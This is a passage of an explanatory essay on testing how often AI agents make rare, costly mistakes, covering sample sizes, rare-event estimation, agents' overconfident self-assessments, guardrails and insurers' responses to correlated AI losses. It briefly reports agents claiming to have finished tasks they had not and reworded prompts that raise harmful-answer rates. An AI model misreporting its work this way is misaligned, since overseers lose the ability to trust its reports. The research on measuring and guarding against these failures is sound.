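| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 2,000 (machine parts) | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 10 million (irreversible losses) | 30 million | 47 million |

The firm can decide which failures count. If it wants a bound on severe failures only, small mistakes don't spoil the test.

If the agent places 20 orders a day, as the buyer does, 6,000 orders will take 300 working days. Simulated orders are quicker to run, but someone still has to judge whether the agent got each one right. A checker who catches only 80% of mistakes would have to review 7,500 orders without finding a mistake to support the same bound.

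Many agents that are good enough would fail this test. An agent that gets one order in 4,000 wrong, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting 6,000 right in a row. An agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the firm tested 14 such agents, at least one would have about an even chance of passing, so the firm should consider how many agents it rejected when deciding how much to trust one that passed.

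### Repeated runs of the same task

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but runs of the same task often succeed or fail together. Suppose the firm has 50 test tasks and runs each one 20 times. A common correction for this kind of clustering is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. The correlation is 0 for agent B, which fails at random, and 1 for agent A, which always fails on the same invoices. If ρ is 0.5, the firm's 1,000 runs count as 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95, independent runs. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% rather than 0.3%. More repeats of the same tasks would hardly help, because the effective sample cannot exceed 50 / 0.5, or 100. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would count as 1,000 independent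 runs.

The correction was designed for averages and is only approximate for a test with no failures. Under one common model of how failure rates vary between tasks, the bound would be 1.7%. The firm also can't estimate the correlation ρ unless some runs fail. A cautious firm would count its 50 tasks and ignore the repeats, which gives a bound of about 6%.

Failures can cluster even among tasks that look almost identical. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. One problem was to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler had. When gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, got it wrong, the fraction of blue balls was 2/7 about 82% of the time. A test without that fraction would have missed most of these failures, however many times it repeated the other versions.

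### What a clean record predicts

The firm may care less about the failure rate than about whether the next batch of orders will go through without a mistake. Bayesian statistics can answer this, given a prior, which is a statement of how likely each possible failure rate was before the test. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m are also clean is then

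(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is just over a half. After 6,000 clean orders, the firm has about an even chance of getting through another 6,000 without a mistake. It can be 95% confident of avoiding a mistake only for the next 315 orders, or roughly three weeks' worth.

A uniform prior is pessimistic for an agent that already works well, since it gives a failure rate above 50% the same weight as one below 50%. A firm with good reason to expect a low failure rate can use a more favourable prior and get a better forecast, but the extra confidence comes from that reason, not from the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that a program that has run without failure for some time has about an even chance of running that long again without failure, unless strong evidence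 from elsewhere supports more confidence.

### Why there is no 99% time horizon

A METR researcher estimates that measuring 99% time horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. METR's whole suite has only 228 tasks, many of them closely related.

The tasks would have to be diverse and realistic because a narrow set could leave out the kind that an agent fails in real use. The share of tasks that are broken, unfair or wrongly marked would also have to be far below 1%. If it were 2%, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

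Mistakes in the marking can also lead researchers to overlook real failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) notes that researchers often stop using a benchmark once models score about 95%, because they assume the remaining errors are faults in the benchmark. Some of those errors may be real model failures.

The firm would need an even more accurate answer key to test for one failure in 2,000. If one in 1,000 of the key's answers were wrong, a perfect agent would appear to fail about six of 6,000 orders. Someone could re-examine those six, but they would be unlikely to check an order where the agent and the key made the same mistake.

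### When the work or the agent changes

A clean test is evidence about work that resembles the test. Suppose that six of the firm's 6,000 test orders were in a foreign currency and the agent got them all right. Six clean trials give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate for foreign-currency orders. This hardly matters while such orders are one in 1,000. If they grow to a tenth of the firm's orders, the agent could be getting almost 4% of all orders wrong without contradicting the test.

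Even rewording a request can change how often a model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in eight million attempts. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, which mostly swapped in synonyms, the estimate was 28%. A tester who saw no harmful answers in millions of runs with the original wording would have learned little about the failure rate with the new one.

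A new version of the model raises a similar problem. Suppose the developer releases an update after the firm has completed its 6,000 clean orders, and the firm thinks there is a 2% chance that the update introduced a fault affecting 1% of orders. That possibility alone adds an average of one failure per 5,000 orders, which is 40% of what the firm can accept. If the new version completes 300 orders without a mistake, the chance that it has the fault drops to about 0.1%.

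The firm therefore doesn't have to start from nothing after every update if it has good reason to think that most of the agent's behaviour is unchanged. But 300 orders are enough only for a fault that affects about one order in 100. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 orders. At 20 orders a day, that would take 150 working days, and the developer might release another update before then.

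### Software and driverless cars

Long before language models, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether testing could show that software meets the most demanding safety targets. By the rule of three, showing that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With ten thousand copies running day and night, it would still take 34 years.

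Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, still require too much testing. Running several separately written programs together would help if they failed independently, but ordinary testing can't establish independence when failures are so rare.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't show the cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them.

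Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, has now driven almost that far. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three such crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be luck.

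The same 271 million miles are much weaker evidence about deaths than about serious crashes, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many failures a tester would expect at the rate they want to rule out. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to have dozens of serious crashes but only about three deaths, at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths. Even one death in Waymo's record would leave the comparison inconclusive, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most one about 20% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it doesn't report a separate rate for them.

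The results for serious crashes also apply only to certain conditions. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven too little. Analysts caution that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The cars can also request information from a human in confusing situations, so the figures describe a system that includes remote help. The figures combine many software releases, and Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions about each one.

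Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads. Before each release, it uses other methods to decide whether the software is safe enough. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations don't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but they replay crashes that people caused, so they wouldn't reveal a mistake that only the software makes.

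### Extrapolating from near misses

A count of failures ignores how close each success came to failing. Hydrologists use this kind of information when they estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood by extrapolating from the highest water levels in a much shorter record. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI models.

They estimated the probability p that each test prompt would lead a model to misbehave, for example by explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. Then they converted it to a score:

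score = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given level tends to fall in a straight line as that level rises. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. To forecast the riskiest of 90,000 prompts, they read off the score that one prompt in 90,000 should exceed.

Of the misuse forecasts made from 900 prompts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the tests of worst-prompt forecasts for misuse, 34% of forecasts were too low. Such forecasts are useful to a developer who wants early warning of a problem. But if the firm's estimate were ten times too low, a forecast of one failure in 2,000 would mean a true rate of one in 200.

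The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example where the second assumption fails. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about 100. The highest test scores would then come from different kinds of prompt and might provide no information about the dangerous ones.

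Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. They propose training models to make such forecasts more accurate. This training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and it also improved forecasts on the toxic prompts. A developer could train a model this way, but a firm that buys access to a finished model usually couldn't.

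### Making rare failures more common

Testers can also use conditions that make failures more likely and then correct for the change. If foreign suppliers receive 1% of the firm's orders but make up half of its tests, each failure on a foreign order should count as a fiftieth of a failure. This method, called *importance sampling*, can estimate a rare failure rate from far fewer trials, as long as the tester knows how much more common each case is in the tests than in actual use.

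Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how often random input would make a tiny language model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about four billion runs and allowed each method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best. A method that extrapolated from patterns inside the model did less well but still beat ordinary sampling.

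A later comparison using the same models was less favourable. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest outputs. It then wrongly estimated their probability as zero, which is the most dangerous error for a firm. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

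Parulekar and Liu proposed breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. An output with a one-in-a-million probability might be split into six successive stages, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method's estimates were usually closer to the true probability than those of the best existing alternative, which tended to overestimate. But the alternative scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Penalising underestimates heavily is probably the better standard for severe failures, where a needless check does much less harm than a missed disaster.

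Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on full-sized models. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for how much more likely each answer had become. Their results matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per question, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The ordinary samples also showed that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

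The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and an AI judge that recognises harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, so the method's accuracy for agents working through many steps is unknown. They compared its estimates with 10,000 samples, which is too few to confirm estimates as low as one in eight million.

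*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also warns that importance sampling can become unstable or miss a kind of failure altogether if the altered model seldom fails in that way but the original does. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model, concentrating on partly written answers that seem informative about the rare event. The paper describes the analysis of rare events in language models as still at an early stage.

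Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to ordinary mistakes. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would take ten million ordinary runs. They instead tested random versions of a maths problem, found which numbers led to mistakes and then tested those numbers more often. In the best case, this cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 156. It also revealed differences that a normal benchmark would hide. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But the method only works if some failures turn up in the first round of tests, and Kim and colleagues left out cases where a model failed too rarely.

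The firm could use the same idea to look for failures, but it would be less useful for showing that there are none. Suppose 2% of the firm's orders go to foreign suppliers, and the agent gets 2% of those wrong and never fails on the rest. In 6,000 randomly chosen tests, the firm would see two or three failures on average. If half of the tests were foreign orders, it would see about 60. With a different agent, the firm might see no failures in either set of tests. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about one in 2,000 from the random set and one in 1,000 from the second set. The second bound is higher because that set includes only 3,000 tests of the kind of order that makes up 98% of the firm's work.

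## Can an AI judge its own rare and severe errors?

A firm that can't run thousands of tests might ask the agent how likely it is to make a mistake on each order. If the estimates were accurate, the firm could check only the orders whose estimated error rate is above the break-even rate. Researchers have tried this mostly with ordinary failures, which happen often enough for them to compare the estimates with the results.

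### Predicting ordinary failures

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software projects that average 107 lines of code across four files. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance that the first would succeed. It could read the project's files but couldn't run the tests. It gave one estimate before the work began, three during it and one after seeing the finished code. In another version of the final estimate, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs first.

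The table shows the average estimates, with discrimination scores in brackets. These scores measure how well the estimates separated successes from failures (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
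| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate was far too high, and the estimates did little to separate good work from bad. For all three models, the estimates made before the work discriminated slightly better than the ordinary ones made after it, perhaps because plausible-looking code raises a model's estimate. But 100 tasks are too few to be sure. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for discrimination is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

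Looking for bugs made the estimates less overconfident but didn't clearly make them more informative. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so the firm could have done as well by subtracting 11 or 12 points from every ordinary estimate. The other two models lowered theirs more on failures than on successes, as a useful review should, but the difference could be due to chance.

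If a firm accepted any change that the reviewing agent rated at 70% or more and had a programmer check the rest, it would accept 72% of the failed attempts unchecked, based on Kaddour and colleagues' figures for the three models combined. If the agent looked for bugs first, the firm would still accept 45% of the failed attempts.

Estimates made during the work weren't much more help. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, which is below its actual success rate. The estimates fell slightly further on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed, so a firm that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have been about as likely to stop an attempt that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

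*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked AI agents to estimate, after each use of a tool, how likely they were to complete their task. On 499 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at telling which tasks they would complete, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

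The same researchers also tested whether models could use their estimates to decide which work to take on. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could do would earn about 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half and made money, although it got no better at telling which ones it could do. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

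People are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues cite research in which language models were about as good as people at judging their chances of answering trivia and similar questions correctly. Barkan's team had no human comparison for its own programming tasks.

### Newer models

Overconfidence is still common in 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) covers tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated by 38 and 41 points. Every model lowered its estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than its success rate fell.

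An AI's probability estimate may also contain no more information than its yes-or-no answer. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed artificial data on investment returns and estimated the chance that their forecasting model would beat a simple benchmark. When agents running on Opus, Sol and Terra concluded that it would, they gave average probabilities of 59%, 69% and 66%, but they were right 41%, 48% and 35% of the time. Knowing the probability as well as the conclusion hardly improved predictions of which forecasting models would succeed.

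Models can err in either direction when they judge their own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which agents rebuilt a program from its compiled version and documentation, then guessed their own score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes guessing above 90 when it had scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

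But on one project, a rebuild of the programming language PHP, both Sol and Opus 5 recognised that the work had gone badly and still guessed scores of about 70, when the actual scores were 7 and 14.5. If a firm had noticed that Opus 5 usually rated its work too low and had raised all its ratings by ten points, the rating for the PHP project would have been even less accurate. A model's average bias may therefore be a poor guide to its bias on the jobs that go most wrong.

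### Why rare errors are harder to judge

Researchers usually grade probability estimates with a scoring rule. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the estimate and the result, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. If the true chance of failure is p and the model's estimate is q, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term remains even when the estimate is perfect, because nobody can know how each attempt will turn out. The second term is the extra penalty for getting the probability wrong. It depends only on the difference between q and p, so it is tiny whenever both are small, even if one is 100 times the other.

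The *log score* is stricter about small probabilities. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever happened, which makes the extra penalty for a wrong estimate

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table compares two mistakes under both rules.

| Estimated chance of failure | True chance of failure | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
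|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.087 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0036 |

The Brier score penalises the second mistake about 40,000 times less than the first, and the log score about 24 times less. Yet the second mistake could matter far more to the firm. If a failure costs $50,000 and happens once in 100,000 orders, the expected loss is 50 cents per order, so a $20 check would waste money. At one in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 per order, and the same check is worth paying for if it catches 80% of failures.

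Predicting a zero chance of failure when the true rate is one in 1,000 also adds only 0.000001 to a model's expected Brier penalty. The log score would give that prediction an infinite penalty, but only if a failure occurs during the test. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In that case, a prediction of one in 100,000 would score better than the correct prediction of one in 1,000 under either rule.

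The same shortage of examples affects training. Most of the text a language model learns from was written before the model existed, so it contains little about that model's failures. Developers can also train a model on its own attempts, but 10,000 attempts would include only about ten failures of a kind that happens once in 1,000. Those ten might share nothing the model could learn to recognise.

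With several thousand tests, the firm could find out whether the agent's estimate of one mistake in 1,000 orders was right on average. It would need many more to find out whether the agent could identify the risky orders. Suppose that a tenth of the firm's orders for machine parts have a 1% chance of a $50,000 mistake and the rest have none. The average is one in 1,000, so an agent that gave that figure for every order would be perfectly calibrated. But the firm would have to check every order to catch the mistakes, which would cost $20,000 per 1,000 orders. If the agent could pick out the risky tenth, the firm would catch just as many mistakes for $2,000.

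### Why severe errors are harder still

Nearly all of these studies ask an agent whether it will succeed, not how much damage it might do. Agents B and C from the invoice example would both be perfectly calibrated if they gave themselves a 90% chance of success on every invoice, even though only C sometimes sends $50,000 to the wrong account.

Training on pass-or-fail results has the same limitation. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) sorts a model's attempts into four groups by whether the model predicted success and whether it succeeded. It treats confident failures as the most consequential group, which makes sense for a firm that relies on the model's confidence. But that group includes both a confident error in a reference number and a confident payment to the wrong account.

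A developer could instead grade failures by how much harm they do, but the agent would often lack the facts to predict that. Whether a wrong machine part stops the production line may depend on whether there is a spare in the storeroom, and the harm from deleting a database depends on whether last night's backup worked. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues for building agents that know when not to act, points out that the harm from an irreversible action also includes everything that follows from it. An early mistake can rule out later corrections, and nobody may know at the time which corrections will be needed.

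The firm can supply some of this information itself. If it gives the agent a list of parts that can stop production, the agent doesn't have to guess which orders are critical. The firm could also ask the agent only for the probability of an error and multiply that by the firm's own estimate of the loss. This works if the agent can estimate the probability of each kind of error separately, because it may be much more likely to get a reference number wrong than an account.

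Some evidence suggests that agents can recognise harm when asked about it. In *Under the Influence* (2026), agents received advice that could help or hinder their work, and they often followed it either way. When the researchers asked them to rate the value of following each piece of advice before they saw the results, their ratings reliably distinguished helpful from harmful advice for every model and task. The researchers concluded that the agents could judge the advice but tended not to, probably because they trusted the adviser too readily. A firm may therefore benefit somewhat from asking an agent what could go wrong before it acts.

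The ratings ran from −1, for an action completely against the task's objective, to 1. An action that wastes an afternoon could get the same −1 as one that bankrupts the firm. Some harmful advice could also get a good rating even when the average ratings differ reliably, and a firm worried about severe failures would need to know how often that happens.

### Errors that come without doubt

An agent can sometimes see that it might be wrong. If the amount on a smudged invoice could be read as either $1,800 or $7,800, the agent can report lower confidence. But if the supplier has changed banks and the agent doesn't know it, the agent will be as confident as if it were paying the right account, because its estimate of success depends on the same false belief as the payment.

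Suppose an agent pays 99.9% of invoices correctly when its information is right, but its information is wrong for 2% of invoices and those payments all fail. Its overall success rate is about 98%. If it judges each payment by the information it has, it will report a 99.9% chance of success every time. To report 98%, it would have to know how often its information is wrong, which it can't learn by examining a single invoice more carefully.

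Agents often act on beliefs they haven't checked. *Claw-Eval* classified 648 cases in which a model failed a task in all three attempts. The most common cause, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents forecast world events from news that arrives over time. The paper describes agents treating their own earlier notes as established facts and then making overconfident mistakes.

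False reports of finished work may have a similar cause. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could use email and run commands. In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. It isn't clear whether those agents believed the task was complete or were just producing the expected answer.

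New evidence can make an overconfident AI reviewer more doubtful. In one task that Kaddour and colleagues describe, a programming agent had to make a library catalogue's search results include an extra identifier. The agent reviewing its work saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A version of the reviewer told to look for bugs read further and found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, so it gave the change a 25% chance. The change did fail. The first reviewer could also have found the problem if it had looked at the rest of the program.

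Just as an agent that fixes every mistake that triggers an error message leaves only silent ones, an agent that checks whatever seems doubtful leaves only the errors it was confident about. Its failures could become rarer but harder for it to predict. This might partly explain why some of the newest models in the Princeton study are worse than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, though the study didn't test that explanation.

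### Whether training can fix this

The best argument for trusting self-assessment is that developers can train models to do it better. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, the model took an action and gave its confidence that it would complete the whole task. The training rewarded it for completing the task and for giving confidence close to the actual result, measured in most versions by the Brier score.

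Four versions of the training reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the model learning how rarely it succeeds. Before training, its average confidence was 48%, although only 6% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. (Failed attempts have more steps, so they count for more in this figure.) Training lowered its average confidence to between 8% and 16%. As Hathidara points out, a model that reported the average success rate at every step would have almost no calibration error but would give no information about any particular task.

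The model learned more than the average. Discrimination in the first three steps of a task rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of those early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Most of the gain came from recognising earlier which tasks the model would fail. It didn't clearly get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although it did improve at this in a second simulation.

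These are useful gains for deciding which work to give a weak agent. The requirements for unsupervised work are far stricter, and several features of the training would prevent the model from meeting them:

- The model had to give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. If it failed once in 1,000 attempts, it could say 99, which is ten times too pessimistic, or 100, which means never.
- One version of the reward included a bonus for confidence near 50%, to stop the model from going to extremes. With the weights used, an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time would get its highest expected reward by reporting 86%.
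- The main training run involved 2,880 attempts. A disaster with a probability of one in 1,000 would have happened about three times.
- Calibration error groups estimates into ten equal bands, so everything above 90% is counted together. If a model reported a failure rate of one in 100,000 on every task when the true rate was one in 1,000, its calibration error would be only about 0.001.

A developer could easily change the first two by asking for failures per million and dropping the bonus. Examples would still be scarce, and the developer would still need enough tests to show that the training had worked. The small model also stayed overconfident in its highest band of confidence, where a firm would look for work it could leave unchecked.

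The same reasoning applies to the newer models that Rabanser and colleagues found to be better calibrated without special training. Their tests show that these models estimate success rates of 50% or 80% more accurately. A model could do that well and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about a one-in-1,000 failure, because the error would be too small to affect its score.

The firm could instead use its own records to correct an agent's estimates. If the agent had been right on 70% of the orders it rated at 90%, the firm could read "90%" as 70%. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple correction of this kind reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, although it couldn't improve discrimination. But to read the agent's highest rating as "less than one mistake in 2,000", the firm would need about 6,000 checked orders with that rating and no mistakes. The firm would therefore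 still need to test orders, though the agent's confidence may help it decide which ones.

### Forecasting severe failures directly

No published study appears to have compared agents' estimates of the probability of their own rare, severe failures with measured rates. The closest is probably a study of predictive guardrails, which use an AI model to forecast the consequences of an agent's actions before the agent takes them.

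Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave seven models recordings of agents doing simulated office work and household tasks. The models had to predict whether the agent's next action, and later actions up to five steps further on, would break a safety rule. Some models missed many of the violations but were still accurate overall, because most actions were safe and predicting "safe" was usually right. Several missed many more violations when predicting later actions. The problem would be worse for rarer events. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that always predicts "safe" is 99.9% accurate but misses every dangerous action.

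The forecasts were yes or no, so the study can't show whether a model can distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. The safety rules also covered less severe harm. A model that did well on this test might still be unable to forecast rare disasters, but there is little reason to expect a model to forecast them if it misses common violations a few steps ahead.

Zhao and colleagues also tried using forecasts to block risky actions. In the office tasks, this raised the safety scores of all four agents tested by about 3 to 10 points out of 100, though the agents used more than six times as much text. Results on the household tasks were mixed. For one agent, replacing the content of the forecasts with irrelevant material raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered the task-completion score by about ten. The interruption itself may have made the agent more cautious, regardless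 of the forecast's content. A firm can therefore benefit from a guardrail like this without evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

Researchers could run a direct test on simple work, such as the maths problem on which Kim and colleagues measured two models' failure rates at below 0.1%. They could ask each model how often it would get that problem wrong and check whether its answer was even within a factor of ten of the measured rate. This would be much harder for payments or medical advice, because someone would first have to find out how often severe failures happen.

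## What changes when errors share a cause?

An agent that pays one firm's invoices probably pays invoices for thousands of other firms too. If it has a flaw, all of them could lose money on the same day. A firm's own checker can also miss the flaw if it is another copy of the same model. Even a model from a different company sometimes makes the same mistake. Errors like these, which tend to occur together because they share a cause, are *correlated*.

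### One model with many users

Suppose 10,000 firms use the same agent, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten firms have a failure each day. More than 20 firms would have failures on the same day only about once in 600 days, and a day without any failures would come about once in 60 years. If instead every failure has a shared cause, such as a faulty update, all 10,000 firms have a failure on one day in 1,000, and none do on the other 999.

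The average is ten failures a day whether the failures are independent or share a cause. A support team that can repair 20 a day would nearly always keep up with independent failures, but it would need 500 days to repair all the failures from one shared cause.

The two cases also differ for an insurer. If each failure costs $1,000, an insurer covering all 10,000 firms pays out $3.65 million a year on average. With independent failures, payouts hardly vary, and $3.8 million would cover them in 99 years out of 100. With shared failures, the insurer would pay nothing in 69% of years but $10 million for each bad day, and it would need $20 million to cover its payouts as reliably. Insuring more firms would increase the payout for each bad day but wouldn't make bad days any easier to predict.

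Even a weak correlation between firms' failures can make the daily total much more variable. As with repeated test runs, a correlation of ρ between any two firms' failures multiplies the variance of the daily total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of firms. With 10,000 firms, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation about tenfold, from 3 failures a day to 32.

No single firm could tell from its own records whether its failures are shared with other firms, since it would have one every 2.7 years on average either way. The developer could also overestimate how much testing the agent has had. If failures are fully shared, 10,000 firms using the agent for 100 days without a failure amount to only 100 trials, not a million, and an agent with a one-in-1,000 daily risk has a 90% chance of passing them all.

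A shared cause does make a fault easier to notice and correct, because thousands of users report the same problem and the developer can fix it once for everyone. This limits the damage when the harm builds slowly, but it can't recover money or data that every firm lost in the first hour.

### How insurers have responded

In November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were reported to have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate liability policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* reports that Berkley's exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb one customer's loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more claims with a shared cause. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG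 said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, published optional forms for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes one that applies to bodily injury and property damage as well as advertising injury. The law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out that many existing policies still cover AI losses. A firm's cover could therefore change at its next renewal even if its AI agent stays the same.

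Fear of simultaneous losses only partly explains the exclusions. They would also apply to one false statement by one chatbot, and insurers have few past claims to help them set a price, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. But Chubb does tell its customers, in its *AI risk manager guide*, that AI errors replicate across transactions and that losses may become more correlated.

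Specialist cover is limited. Hindustan Times reports in *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, and that the head of another AI insurer says the billions of dollars of cover the biggest developers want doesn't exist. Even with a limit for each customer, an insurer can face huge losses if many customers claim at once. If 1,000 of them made full $50 million claims after the same failure, the insurer would owe $50 billion. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents.

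### When one AI checks another

Shared causes also weaken checks within a firm. If a worker and a checker each fail on 1% of orders, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same order only 0.01% of the time. Reliability engineers use a *common-cause model* for cases where failures aren't independent. It assumes that a share β of each one's failures comes from causes that affect both at once, and that the rest are independent. If each fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is about

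βq + ((1 − β)q)²

When q is 1% and a fifth of failures are shared, this comes to 0.2% plus 0.006%, or about one order in 500. That is about 20 times what the rate would be if failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from shared failures.

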